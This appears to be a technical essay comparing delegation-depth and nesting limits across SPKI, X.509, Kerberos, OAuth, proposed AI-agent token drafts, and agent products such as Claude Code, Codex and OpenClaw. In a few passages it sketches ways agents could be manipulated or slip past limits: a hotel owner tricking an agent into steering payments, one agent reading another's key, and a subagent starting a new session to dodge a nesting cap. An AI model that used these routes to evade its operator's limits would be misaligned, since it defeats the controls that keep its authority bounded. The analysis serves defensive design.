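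With a numeric limit, the administrator could have written 2 in the manager's certificate. The HR employee would have had 1 and the finance employee 0. If HR later added a team leader between the manager and the HR employee, the team leader would have 1 and the HR employee 0, so the HR employee could no longer authorise anyone. Only the administrator could fix this, by issuing a larger number. Under the yes-or-no rule, the reorganisation would not have caused this problem.

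The yes-or-no rule relies instead on the HR employee. If the employee carelessly allows the finance worker to delegate, the worker can let in anybody, and so can everybody they let in. A limit of 2 would prevent this. If the issuer deals directly with the final holder, as the Commerce Department does, it can forbid delegation and doesn't need a number.

The laptop example is less convincing than it looks, because a yes-or-no permission has the same problem. A holder whose certificate forbids delegation cannot create a temporary laptop key either. SPKI solved this by granting the authority to a name, which would also have worked with a numeric limit if changes of key under one name had not counted toward it. X.509 does roughly this by exempting self-issued certificates. Such an exemption in SPKI would have left the same loophole, since an attacker with brief access to the key could have attached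 the name to a key of his own.

The old number could also express everything that the new permission can. An issuer who did not know how deep a chain would go could have written an asterisk, while one who did could have written a number such as 2. Unpredictability is therefore a good reason not to require a number, but it does not fully explain why the group removed the option. The group probably wanted simplicity. Ellison, Frantz and Thomas had already listed a "bare minimum of options" among their goals, because every option makes the software larger and more complicated. An extra number can also lead to bugs, and developers were still fixing errors in the path length checks of X.509 libraries decades later.

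### How much does depth limit the number of holders?

The width argument can be put in numbers. Suppose the source passes authority to *b* parties, each of them passes it to *b* more, and a limit allows *d* hops. There are *b* holders at the first hop, *b*² at the second, and so on, which makes the total

*b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*

If *b* is greater than 1, this equals *b*(*b*^*d* − 1)/(*b* − 1).

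| Fan-out (*b*) | Depth limit (*d*) | Largest number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,046 |
| 10 | 2 | 110 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,110 |
| 100 | 2 | 10,100 |

A lower depth limit can allow more holders. If each company can delegate to only one other, a limit of ten hops allows ten holders. If each can delegate to ten others, a limit of three hops allows 1,110. If holders can appoint as many others as they like, even a limit of one hop sets no maximum number of holders.

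The limit still has some effect. With a fan-out of ten, lowering the limit from three to two removes 1,000 of the 1,110 possible holders. Removing one level generally divides the total by roughly the fan-out. This arithmetic supports the group's claim that depth is not a *tight* control, but it does not show that a depth limit is useless when something else keeps the fan-out low.

Attenuation does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose Alice's authority reaches 1,110 companies and each can spend up to €900. If the bank checks each payment only against the credential used to make it, together they can spend €999,000, even though none of them has more authority than she granted. One of the 1997 draft's examples had this weakness. It let a holder approve spending up to a certain amount per purchase order and pass on the same limit or a lower one, but did not limit the total. The bank can prevent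 this by keeping a running total against Alice's original grant.

Certificate designers may have concentrated on depth because it is the part of the tree that a verifier can see. The bank receives one chain, from Alice to the company making the request, and can count the certificates in it. It cannot tell how many others each company has signed, because a holder can sign any number of certificates without telling anybody.

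Dividing a budget among the branches, as SIP does, would not work against dishonest holders in this setting. A company with a budget of ten could write ten into each of its ten certificates, and every chain would look valid on its own. Only a party that sees all the branches can enforce a limit on width. A KDC or an authorization server could see them all, because every hop needs a credential from it, but neither the Kerberos nor the OAuth rules require it to count them.

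### Ending a chain without counting

Any holder of a Biscuit token can narrow it without asking the issuer, as with macaroons. Neither format has a hop limit, and an effective one would be hard to add because most of these tokens are bearer tokens. The November 1997 draft of SPKI compares a bearer credential to cash and a certificate to a cheque. Passing on a bearer token means copying it, which leaves no trace to count. A verifier could count the restrictions that holders have added, but a holder can add several without passing the token on, or pass it on without adding any.

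Macaroons limit a chain through their restrictions. No later holder can remove a deadline that Alice set, for example. She can also require whoever uses the token to prove control of a particular key, so others can't use the token unless the key's owner lends them the key or signs for them.

Biscuit is an open-source token format that uses public-key signatures, so a verifier does not need the issuer's secret key. A token consists of signed blocks and a private key for signing the next block. To narrow the token, the holder adds a block of restrictions, signs it with that key, and replaces the key with a new one. To prevent anyone from adding more blocks, the holder can seal the token by using the key for a final signature and then discarding it.

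Sealing a token resembles the "no" in a yes-or-no permission, but it only stops later holders from narrowing the token. They can still copy the whole token to somebody else. If the booking service receives a sealed token for €400 and needs the payment service to spend €100 of it, the booking service can only pass on the token for the full €400. The no-control camp had warned that restrictions on delegation could lead to worse practice, as happens here. Sealing is more useful when the token also names the key of the last party that should use it.

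Amazon Web Services (AWS) limits time instead of depth. A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a user or program can take on temporarily. In role chaining, a program uses the credentials of one role to take on another. AWS limits the new session to one hour, even if the administrator allows sessions of up to twelve hours for that role. Each role also has a policy that lists who may take it on, like the lists on Kerberos accounts.

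The one-hour limit restarts with every new session, so it does not limit the chain as a whole. If two roles may each take on the other, a program that has one can keep its access indefinitely by switching between them before each hour ends. Its permissions also do not have to shrink, since it gets whatever the new role allows. A time limit ends a chain only if later holders inherit the original deadline, as they do with macaroons and SPKI certificates.

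SPKI can also reduce the harm from a careless intermediary by requiring more than one signature. For example, an issuer can grant authority to three keys and require signatures from two of them, so a thief who steals one key still needs another. Clarke points out that if the issuer also allows delegation, two of the three key owners could each delegate their share to Alice, whose signature alone would then be enough. An issuer who wants two people to approve every request has to forbid delegation and check that different people control the keys.

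### Formal logics and the number

Researchers who turned these systems into formal logic had to state precisely what a chain of delegations means. *A Formal Semantics for SPKI* (Howell and Kotz, 2000) builds on a relation called "speaks for". If the booking service speaks for Alice on hotel payments, the logic treats any statement the service makes about hotel payments as Alice's too.

They prove that a chain of these relations can be reduced to a single one. Suppose the booking service speaks for Alice on a set of statements *S*, and the payment service speaks for the booking service on a set *T*. The payment service then speaks for Alice on every statement in both sets, written *S* ∩ *T*. SPKI verifiers get the same result when they combine certificates in pairs.

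Limits on purpose and time fit naturally into this logic. Howell and Kotz treat "pay on Friday" and "pay on Saturday" as different statements, so the set of delegated statements can leave out Saturday. Depth does not fit, because the collapsed relation has a set of statements but no record of how many steps produced the relation. The rule that joins two steps works whether or not Alice wanted the booking service to delegate, so on its own it matches the no-control camp's position. A logic that limits depth has to add something to the relation.

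*Delegation Logic* (Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum, 2003) did let policy writers limit how deep a delegation may go. It lists control over further delegation among the features a good permissions language should offer. The paper covers trust in statements as well as permission to act. In one example, a hospital accepts another hospital's word on who is a physician. With a depth limit, the first hospital could accept the second's own statements but reject those of a staffing agency that the second had given the job to. A number makes sense here because it measures how far the hospital is relying on other people's judgement, the problem that Szabo raised.

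Li and colleagues separately require that the time a verifier takes to check a request against a policy grow only moderately with the number of policies and credentials. A designer can therefore aim for fast checking without limiting depth, and a depth limit does not necessarily make checking fast.

*SecPAL* (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, 2006), a language for decentralised permissions, lets the person who delegates allow further delegation to a fixed depth or without limit. This restores the choice that SPKI offered before 1997. A language for comparing policies can easily offer several rules, but with a certificate format, many independent programs must apply each rule in the same way.

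### Four technologies compared

None of the four technologies limits fan-out. Software checks a certificate chain only when somebody uses it, while a Kerberos KDC or an OAuth authorization server can refuse a hop before it happens.

| Technology | What it limits | Who sets the limit | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.509 CA certificates | The number of further CAs in the path, not counting certificates that a CA issues to itself | The CA above, which may leave it out | The browser or other software that receives the path |
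| Proxy certificates | The number of further proxies, with no exemptions | The user, and then each proxy holder for the proxies below; all may leave it out | The machine that receives the proxy, which can apply a stricter limit of its own |
| Kerberos constrained delegation | Which services may act for users at which other services, and which users no service may act for; not the number of hops | Administrators, in the accounts of users and services | The KDC, before it issues each ticket |
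| OAuth token exchange | Whatever the operator chooses, such as the client, the target or the scope; the standard sets no number of hops | The operator of the authorization server | The authorization server, at each exchange |

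## How would the token formats proposed for AI agents limit depth?

Several token formats proposed for AI agents include a maximum number of hops. SPKI's designers removed such a limit from their certificates in 1997, partly because nobody could predict the right number. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) and *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) each describe a signed token that contains a maximum depth. An agent that holds one can write a narrower token for a subagent without contacting an authorization server, and whoever receives the final request checks the whole chain. Li (2026) proposes a limit called `max_delegation_depth` for delegation from one OAuth client to another. McGuinness's actor profile also caps the chain, but it keeps the nested actor claim, whose layers don't always match the hops.

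Other proposals record a chain without capping it. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim called `delegation_chain`, which gives the verifier a cryptographically checkable history of the delegations so far. Co-authors Krishnan and Parecki object that an authorization server normally writes this history alone. The actor chains of Prasad and colleagues serve a similar purpose. A verifier that trusts such a record can count the entries and refuse a long chain, but it has to choose the limit itself, whereas in a capped format the issuer chooses the limit and signs it.

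### Individual drafts, not standards

All of these are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that lapse after six months unless the author posts a new revision. When an IETF working group adopts a draft, "ietf" replaces the author's surname in the file name. For example, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists draft-ietf-oauth-status-list, which belongs to the OAuth group. The agent formats in the table still had surnames in their file names, so no group had adopted them at these revisions. Asor's heading mentions WIMSE, the IETF group that works on identities for running software, but this shows only which group Asor intends the work for.

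| Draft | Chain | Revision | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niyikiza | Capped | 01, 15 June 2026; 02 followed by early November | 17 December 2026 (revision 01) |
| Asor | Capped | 01, September 2026 | 7 March 2027 |
| Li | Capped | 03, July 2026 | 25 January 2027 |
| Liu and colleagues | Recorded | 00, March 2026 | 18 September 2026, unless the authors replaced it |

Adoption of these formats may take a while. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) describe an OAuth working group meeting on 1 June at which George Fletcher reported 32 drafts about agents in six months, seven of them on delegation. There were too many for one person to read, so he had used Claude to find and sort them. He wondered how many described deployed systems and how many were AI-generated. Bjorn Hjelm complained that people were proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem. The chair, Rifaat Shekh-Yusef,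 said the group's existing documents had priority and new ones needed discussion on the mailing list and people willing to deploy them.

Two weeks later, Niyikiza posted revision 01 and asked whether the group considered the problem in scope. According to the IETF's mailing list archive, people were still replying to the announcement of revision 02 on 11 November. Niyikiza had also called a side meeting about the tokens at that month's IETF conference. The rules below come from revision 01.

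### Three tokens for one hotel bill

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to arrange the week in Lisbon. The assistant asks the bank's authorization server for a root token. It sends a public key and a list of the tools it wants to use, where a tool is a function that an agent can call, such as one that makes a payment. The server may grant less than the assistant asked for. It writes the assistant's public key into the token and adds two numbers:

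- `del_depth` is the token's position in the chain, which is 0 for a root token.
- `del_max_depth` is the highest position that any token in the chain may have. Here the server writes 2.

The assistant then starts a hotel agent and writes it a child token, which contains the hotel agent's public key. The assistant signs the child token with its own private key. The child token's position must be exactly one higher than its parent's. Its maximum may not be higher than the parent's, and it may not expire later. It may cover only tools that the parent covers, with limits on their arguments that are at least as tight.

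The child token also contains `par_hash`, a digest of the exact content that the bank signed when it issued the root token. The hotel agent follows the same procedure for a payment agent, which gives this chain:

| | Assistant's token | Hotel agent's token | Payment agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with | Bank's key | Assistant's key | Hotel agent's key |
| Holder's key | Assistant's | Hotel agent's | Payment agent's |
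| `del_depth` | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| `del_max_depth` | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `par_hash` | Absent | Digest of the assistant's token | Digest of the hotel agent's token |
| Issued | 10:00 | 10:02 | 10:05 |
| Expires | 11:00 | 10:30 | 10:10 |
| Tools | Pay a hotel, read the balance | Pay a hotel | Pay a hotel |
| Payee | Hotel A, B or C | Hotel B or C | Hotel B |
| Amount | Up to €900 | Up to €400 | Exactly €380 |

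The payment agent is three hops from Alice, but its `del_depth` is 2 because the field counts the tokens that agents have derived from the root token. It leaves out the hop from Alice to her assistant.

None of the three tokens names Alice. Niyikiza leaves out the subject claim because any agent in the chain could write anything there. The bank therefore needs another way to connect the payment to Alice, such as a limit on which account the tool may debit. Asor's tokens keep the subject claim.

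The `par_hash` digest ties the hotel agent's token to a single parent. The assistant's signature alone doesn't, because it proves only that the assistant wrote the token, and the assistant's key may be in several root tokens at once. Suppose it is also in one for Alice's trip to Porto, with the same permissions. Without the digest, someone could present the hotel agent's Lisbon token beneath the Porto root, and the bank would connect the payment with the wrong trip. An approval or cancellation for Lisbon might then not affect the payment. Asor calls this substitution "chain splicing", the name Chhaya gave to the mismatch between subject and actor tokens in an OAuth exchange.

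### What the bank checks, in order

The payment agent sends the bank all three tokens and asks it to pay €380 to Hotel B. It also sends a proof, a short message that specifies the tool, the arguments and the time and is signed with the agent's own key. The bank needs only the root issuer's public key to check the chain and does not contact any server. It refuses the payment as soon as a check fails.

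1. The bank checks that the chain is not empty, that neither the tokens nor the whole chain are too large, and that no token identifier appears twice.
2. It checks the root token's signature. The root must have position 0 and no `par_hash`, it must not have expired, and its maximum must not exceed a ceiling that the bank has set for itself.
3. For each parent and child, it checks the child's signature with the key in the parent token. It then checks that the child's position is one higher than the parent's and not above the parent's maximum or the bank's ceiling, and that the child's maximum is not above the parent's. Next come the dates, the tools and their limits. The last check is the digest.
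4. It checks that the number of tokens is one more than the last token's position.
5. It checks that the last token allows the requested tool with these arguments.
6. It checks the proof with the last holder's public key.

In Alice's chain, the hotel agent's position is 1, one more than 0 and below the maximum of 2. The payment agent's position is 2, one more than 1 and equal to the maximum. The chain has three tokens, one more than the last position, so the depth checks pass.

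A thief who copied the proof could present it again, because the bank accepts proofs up to about 30 seconds old. For payments and other irreversible actions, Niyikiza therefore requires the bank to remember which proofs it has already accepted.

The check for repeated identifiers doesn't prevent loops between agents. If the payment agent writes a new token for the hotel agent, that token has its own identifier, so the same agent can appear in the chain twice. Only the maximum or the expiry time ends such a loop.

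The format also avoids a weakness of ordinary JWTs, in which older software ignores claims it does not recognize. An agent's key signs every child token. A bank with older software would have no reason to trust that key, so it would refuse the token rather than overlook the maximum. Older software might still mistake a root token for an ordinary access token, since the bank's own server signed it. Niyikiza therefore gives root tokens a separate type and forbids clients to use them as ordinary access tokens.

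### A fourth token

Suppose the payment agent starts a helper to check the hotel's invoice and make the payment. The agent signs a fourth token for the helper, with position 3 and a maximum of 3. The bank finds that the signature is genuine and the position is one higher than the parent's. But 3 is above the payment agent's maximum of 2, so the bank refuses the payment, even though the amount and the hotel are within every limit in the chain.

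The payment agent can't get around this by changing the numbers or leaving out its token. If it gives the helper position 2, the position is no longer one higher than its own. If it raises the maximum in its own token, the hotel agent's signature on that token is no longer valid. If it leaves its own token out of the chain, the helper's signature does not match the key in the hotel agent's token.

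Any holder can also end the chain earlier. The assistant could have written a maximum of 1 in the hotel agent's token, and the bank would then have refused the payment agent too.

### The same name with two meanings

Asor uses the same three claim names and also gives the root token position 0. But Asor's verifier requires the last token's position to be *less than* the root's `del_max_depth`, while Niyikiza allows the two to be equal. In Alice's chain both are 2, so a bank following Asor's rules would refuse the payment agent.

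Asor defines the field as the maximum length of the chain, so it counts tokens. Niyikiza's draft defines it as the highest position, with positions numbered from 0.

| `del_max_depth` in the root token | Niyikiza, revision 01 | Asor, revisions 00 and 01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Root token only | Not allowed, because the value must be positive |
| 1 | Root and one child | Root token only |
| 2 | Root, child and grandchild | Root and one child |
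| 5 | Six tokens | Five tokens |

Asor's August revision already had the depth check, and the September revision left it unchanged while rewriting the format for permissions. In Li's draft, a `max_delegation_depth` of 0 means the holder can't delegate the token, which matches Niyikiza's use of 0. X.509 has the same kind of inconsistency between CA certificates and proxy certificates.

Niyikiza and Asor have both asked for `del_depth`, `del_max_depth` and `par_hash` to be added to the public register of JWT claims. A developer who looked up `del_max_depth` there would want a single meaning, but the two drafts count depth differently. Asor hopes the drafts will converge and wants to coordinate the permissions label with Niyikiza, but does not mention this difference.

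If the issuer follows Niyikiza and writes 2 for Alice's chain, a verifier that follows Asor refuses a legitimate payment. If the issuer follows Asor and writes 3 for it, a verifier that follows Niyikiza allows a fourth token that the issuer meant to forbid. The verifier would probably refuse the whole chain anyway, because the two drafts use different labels for their permissions. Such a mix-up is more likely to come from an administrator who copies a number from one product's settings to another's, or from a software library that uses one depth check for both formats.

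Asor's check appears to have another gap. A child token must not raise the maximum, but the verifier compares the chain's length only with the maximum in the root token. Suppose the root token allows 5 and the assistant writes 2 in the hotel agent's token. Under Niyikiza's rules, the lower maximum applies to everyone beneath the hotel agent. Under a literal reading of Asor's rules, the chain can still grow to five tokens, as long as every later token also has a maximum of 2 or less. This looks like an oversight, since the only obvious reason to lower the maximum is to shorten the chain.

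### How high should the limit be?

Niyikiza recommends no particular depth, although the example token has a maximum of 3. Every verifier must limit depth so that an attacker can't exhaust the verifier with a very long chain, but other limits provide much of that protection. Niyikiza recommends a maximum of 256 KB for a whole chain and estimates that a token takes 1 to 4 KB, so a chain of typical tokens would reach the size limit at between 64 and 256 tokens.

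A depth limit is also useful because a bank that accepts a chain relies on every agent in it to have narrowed the authority sensibly. Suppose an attacker who owns Hotel C tricks the hotel agent into limiting the payment agent to Hotel C. The new token passes every attenuation check because it only removes permissions, and the payment agent can then pay only Hotel C. A depth limit reduces the number of agents that could be used this way, but a single compromised agent near the start of the chain can still steer every agent below it.

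A limit can also be too low. If the payment agent can't write a token for its helper, it may share its own token and key with the helper, giving it more authority than it needs. Those who opposed limits on delegation in SPKI made a similar argument. Niyikiza therefore advises issuers to estimate how many levels the work needs and add a margin.

Some of the margin covers hops that involve no new agent. An agent that moves to a new key uses up one level, even if it passes on the same authority. Niyikiza also recommends separate keys for planning and calling tools, which uses up another level. SPKI's old numeric depth limit worked the same way. Because Niyikiza's format counts every change of key, it does not have the loophole that blaufish found in X.509.

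Once a chain reaches its maximum depth, nobody in it can raise the limit. The assistant would have to ask the bank's server for a new root token and start a new chain.

An issuer that adds a generous margin to the maximum risks having its tokens refused. The bank must refuse a root token whose maximum is above the bank's ceiling, even if the chain contains only that token. If the ceiling is 8 and the issuer writes 10 to be safe, the bank will refuse every chain that starts with that root token. In X.509, a path length limit that is higher than necessary does not cause chains to be refused.

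Asor recommends a low maximum and gives 5 as an example, which in that draft means a root token and four levels beneath it. This is within the range Chhaya suggested for OAuth. Asor doesn't explain why 5 is better than 3 or 8.

### The width of the tree

Asor also admits the token does not limit fan-out, and says "the issuing infrastructure" must do so if a deployment needs it. With a maximum depth of 5, counting the root, and ten subagents for each agent, a single root token can lead to a total of 11,111 tokens (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000).

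It is unclear what infrastructure could limit this. Agents write the child tokens themselves, and the server that issued the root token need not be notified. Niyikiza's design explicitly does not require the authorization server to track derived tokens. The bank can't count them either, for the same reason as with certificates. Asor's September revision describes an online alternative, the Delegation Server that Sweeney proposes, as a complement to the tokens. A server that issued every token could count each agent's children, but agents could then no longer delegate without contacting it.

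The number of payments has the same problem. Niyikiza points out that the tokens do not limit how often an agent uses a permitted tool. The payment agent could pay Hotel B €380 repeatedly, with a fresh proof each time, until its token expires at 10:10, so the bank would have to count the payments itself.

### Do parent tokens stay valid?

On the day Niyikiza posted revision 01, Madden (2026) wrote to the OAuth mailing list comparing the format with macaroons. The recipient of a narrowed macaroon cannot recover the broader one, but Niyikiza's format passes the broader tokens along the chain. The payment agent has to send the bank all three tokens, so it has copies of the assistant's and the hotel agent's tokens, and both are still valid. Madden asked what stops an agent at the end of the chain from using one of those broader tokens.

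Niyikiza replied that parent tokens stay valid on purpose, because an assistant often writes narrow tokens for several subagents and needs to keep its own authority to continue working. The bank accepts a request only with a proof signed by the last token's holder, so a copied parent token is useless without the private key of the agent it was written for. If the payment agent presents only the assistant's token, it needs the assistant's signature.

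Madden had also asked why Niyikiza did not simply use macaroons. Niyikiza answered that whoever checks a macaroon needs access to the secret that produced it, or to a service that has that secret. The new tokens are meant to pass between organisations, and the company that checks them should not need to share a secret with the one that issued them.

Niyikiza conceded that the format lacks the property Madden described, and promised to say so in the security section. Someone who steals an agent's private key can use that agent's token until it expires or the bank stops accepting it. Niyikiza's draft recommends short lifetimes and leaves it to other documents to specify how to cancel individual tokens.

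Asor acknowledges the same issue and lists three safeguards. Tokens are short-lived and work only with the holder's key, each child carries a digest of its parent (`par_hash`), and an issuer can add a token to a list of cancelled tokens that verifiers check. The digest does not help much here, because it prevents an attacker from combining a child with the wrong parent but not from using the parent directly. The list helps, but a verifier that works from a stored copy may accept a cancelled token until it fetches an updated list.

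The depth limit, like Niyikiza's answer to Madden, depends on agents keeping their private keys secret from one another. Suppose the payment agent runs on the same machine as the hotel agent and can read its key. The payment agent still can't write a valid token beneath its own, which is already at the maximum depth. But it can use the hotel agent's key to write the helper a token at position 2, and that token can allow up to €400 at Hotel B or Hotel C. The bank would accept the helper as another subagent of the hotel agent.

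## What limits on nesting do agent products and frameworks set today?

Capped tokens for AI agents are still proposals, but some products that run agents already limit how deeply subagents can nest. Usually, a setting in the program that starts the agents prevents it from starting any below a certain layer. This limit counts layers of agents rather than hops of authority, so it works even if the agents carry no credentials.

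### Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. It can give side tasks to subagents so that logs and search results don't fill up the main conversation. In November 2026, subagents could start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH` setting sets this limit.

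In Claude Code, a subagent needs the Agent tool to start another subagent. Claude Code withholds this tool from subagents at the third layer, so they have to do the work themselves and return a summary. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation and its list of tools. A fork at the third layer still has the Agent tool but gets an error if it tries to use it.

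Claude Code's nesting limit can be set to any positive whole number, and 1 turns nesting off. Claude Code ignores other values, so, according to Anthropic, users can adjust the limit but not remove it. Presumably they could still set it to a high number such as 1,000.

Users can also stop a particular subagent from starting others by leaving the Agent tool out of its definition, which works like SPKI's yes-or-no permission. If a custom agent runs as the main conversation, its definition can list the types of subagent it may start, similar to the lists on Kerberos accounts. Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's definition, so the list controls only the first layer of subagents.

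Anthropic changed Claude Code's nesting limit twice within about six weeks of introducing it. Anthropic's *v2.1.172* added nesting on 10 June 2026 and allowed five levels. The cap was meant "to prevent runaway concurrent trees", according to Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026). On 17 July, Anthropic (2026) added a cap of 200 subagents per session "to stop runaway delegation loops". A few days later, version 2.1.217 turned nesting off by default and let at most 20 subagents run at once. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026), a developer blog's summary, listed the end of default nesting as a breaking change. Version 2.1.219 raised the default to three levels in the same week, according to Anthropic's *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026* (2026).

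In August, Anthropic removed Claude Code's cap of 200 total subagents per session so that long sessions could keep starting new ones. SPKI's designers had rejected a numeric limit on delegation depth for a similar reason.

Claude Code also doesn't check the limit of 20 subagents at once when Claude resumes one that had finished, and it doesn't enforce the limit at all in a mode called ultracode. Since July, Claude Code's optional spending cap has also covered subagents. Once a session reaches the cap, Claude can't start more subagents, and those in the background stop.

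All these measures address runaway work but do little to restrict authority, because a subagent at the third layer inherits the main conversation's permission rules by default, just as one at the first layer does. Since a separate change in June, messages that one agent relays from another no longer carry the user's authority, so a subagent can't approve a payment by reporting that Alice agreed to it.

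A nesting limit also depends on the program counting depth correctly. Anthropic corrected Claude Code's counter so that resumed subagents kept their original depth and forks counted toward the limit. Before the fix, forks were exempt, much as self-issued certificates are exempt from the X.509 path length limit.

### Codex and OpenClaw

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a stricter default. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes `agents.max_depth`, which counts layers below the main session and defaults to 1, so the main session can start subagents but they can't start their own. A separate setting, `agents.max_threads`, allows six open agent threads at once. OpenAI gave the same default depth in April and June 2026.

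Vaughan, an independent blogger, gives the clearest account of the reason for the depth limit. *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation* (Vaughan, 2026) warns that a higher limit multiplies costs through recursive delegation. In March, *Codex CLI Subagents* (Vaughan, 2026) described subagents as an experimental feature that users had to turn on. By May they were on by default, and *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2* (Vaughan, 2026) presented the depth limit as the fix for an earlier version in which subagents could keep starting their own subagents indefinitely.

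Users may now have less say in when delegation happens. In September, OpenAI described an intelligence setting called Ultra that lets ChatGPT pass suitable work to subagents without being asked. At the other settings, users have to ask for parallel subagents.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, allows more nesting. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives 5 as both the default and the maximum for the `maxSpawnDepth` setting. An agent at the limit loses the tools for starting and managing subagents. If an operator changes the limit, agents in existing sessions gain or lose those tools accordingly.

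OpenClaw also limits fan-out, which none of the four credential technologies does. Each agent can have five active children by default, and the operator can set the limit from 1 to 20. The stated purpose is to prevent "runaway fan-out from a single orchestrator". The program can enforce the limit because it starts every agent and can therefore track every branch. Five children per agent and five layers allow up to 3,905 subagents (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125), although other limits restrict how many can run at the same time.

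### Frameworks that count turns or steps

Developers who build their own agents often use a framework, a library that calls the model, runs its tools and passes work between agents. The 2025 versions of the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) all had a built-in limit on the amount of work done rather than on the depth of nesting.

| Product and date | Setting | Default | What it counts | At the limit |
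|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH` | 3 | Layers of subagents | The subagent can't start others |
| Codex, June 2026 | `agents.max_depth` | 1 | Layers of subagents | The subagent can't start others |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | `maxSpawnDepth` | 5 | Layers of subagents | The subagent can't start others |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, 2025 | `max_turns` | 10 | Turns, each a model response and the tool calls it makes | The run stops with an error |
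| LangGraph, 2025 | `recursion_limit` | 25 | Steps through a graph of tasks | The run stops with an error |
| Google ADK, 2025 | `max_llm_calls` | 500 | Calls to the model | The run stops with an error |

LangGraph's name for its setting is misleading, since a graph that repeats one task 25 times reaches the limit without any nesting. In the Agents SDK, an agent can hand the conversation to another agent, and the two share a limit of ten turns. But if an agent calls another as a tool, the second agent starts a run with its own ten turns. The total can therefore go well beyond ten, and the setting doesn't restrict how many agents can call one another this way.

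In such frameworks, the developer usually decides which agents can call which. As with the lists on Kerberos accounts, this limits depth unless the permitted calls form a loop.

### Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) are open protocols. MCP gives an agent access to tools and data on a server, and A2A lets agents from different organisations send each other tasks. Neither protocol's 2025 specification defined a hop limit or a record of the agents a request had passed through.

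Under MCP's authorization rules, a server may not forward the access token it received to another service and must use a separate one. This prevents one token from passing through a series of servers, but it doesn't limit the number of servers in the series.

In A2A, the receiving agent identifies its caller by ordinary web credentials. It doesn't have to reveal how it does the work or whether it involves other agents. This lets a company keep its methods private, but the caller then can't tell how many other agents are involved.

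### Authorization servers and credential libraries

OAuth's token exchange standard leaves the limit on chain length to the operator, and AuthPlane, an authorization server for agents, provides a setting for it. According to AuthPlane's *Delegation & Agent Chains*, `token_exchange.max_chain_depth` defaults to 5 and accepts values from 1 to 10. If an exchange would exceed the limit, the server issues no token and returns the error `chain_too_deep`.

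AuthPlane's server never lets a new token have a wider scope than the old one, which is stricter than the standard. An agent may exchange a token if it meets any one of three conditions: it is narrowing its own token, the token names it in `may_act`, or the target service's list of permitted clients includes it. If that list is empty, any client with consent may make the exchange, whereas an empty list of targets on a Kerberos account permits no targets.

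The server also copies the nested actor claims into a flat list, `agent_chain`, which starts with the first agent. A service can use the list to set its own limit, and AuthPlane's sample code refuses sensitive tools to any agent whose list has more than one name. That check seems to conflict with the standard's rule that earlier actors are informational only, which AuthPlane repeats on the same page.

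The list holds eight names and drops the oldest when it is full. If an operator sets the maximum depth to 9 or 10, the first name on the list may no longer be the agent that started the chain. The sample code uses that first name to limit how many requests each originating agent can make, so in a chain that long it would count requests against the wrong agent.

A software library can put the limit in the token instead. OpenWallet Foundation's *Agent-to-Agent Delegation* describes a preview library for Microsoft's .NET platform. Each delegation token contains its depth and a `maxDepth`. The recipient checks every signature in the chain and confirms that each depth is one more than the last and not above the maximum. The stated reason for the limit is that a chain of arbitrary depth would be impossible to audit.

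In the library's example, the first token has depth 0 and a maximum of 2, counted as in Niyikiza's draft. The example doesn't seem to fit the library's attenuation rules, because one agent receives permission to look up a member and passes on permission to query a database, while the rules require both tokens to name the same tool.

### Program limits and credential limits

A program adds one to its count when it starts an agent, while an authorization server or verifier counts tokens derived from other tokens. These counts can differ because many agents can share one token. In Claude Code, for example, subagents can use the main conversation's connection to an MCP server, so the server has no extra token to count when a request comes from the third layer.

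A credential limit also applies wherever the token goes, while a nesting limit applies only to agents that the program starts in the usual way. Claude Code enforces its limit by withholding the Agent tool, so a subagent at the third layer that can run shell commands might be able to use one to launch a new Claude Code session, unless the permission rules forbid it. Anthropic documents sessions that start inside other sessions, and the new session would presumably start its own count of layers.

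Suppose Alice's assistant runs in a program that allows three layers of subagents. It starts a hotel agent, which starts a payment agent, which starts a helper to check the invoice. The helper is at layer three, so the program allows it. Each agent has its own identity at an authorization server with AuthPlane's default maximum of 5, and the operator allows agents to narrow their own tokens. If the server counts every layer of the actor claim, the exchanges go like this:

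| Exchange | Agent | Purpose | Layer in the program | Layers of `act` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant | Narrow Alice's token to hotel bookings | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Hotel agent | Get a token of its own | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Hotel agent | Narrow it to one hotel | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Payment agent | Get a token of its own | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | Payment agent | Narrow it to one invoice | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | Helper | Get a token of its own | 3 | Refused |

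The helper is running but can't get a token, because the agents above it used three of the five layers to narrow their tokens. If they had passed on their broader tokens, the helper's exchange would have been the third and the server would have allowed it.

A chain can also be long without exceeding any nesting limit. Suppose Alice's program allows only one layer of subagents, as Codex does by default. Her assistant starts a hotel agent, which can't start other agents but can send a task over A2A to a travel company's agent. Alice's program treats this as one more tool call. The travel company runs OpenClaw with its default limit, so its agent can start five layers of subagents.

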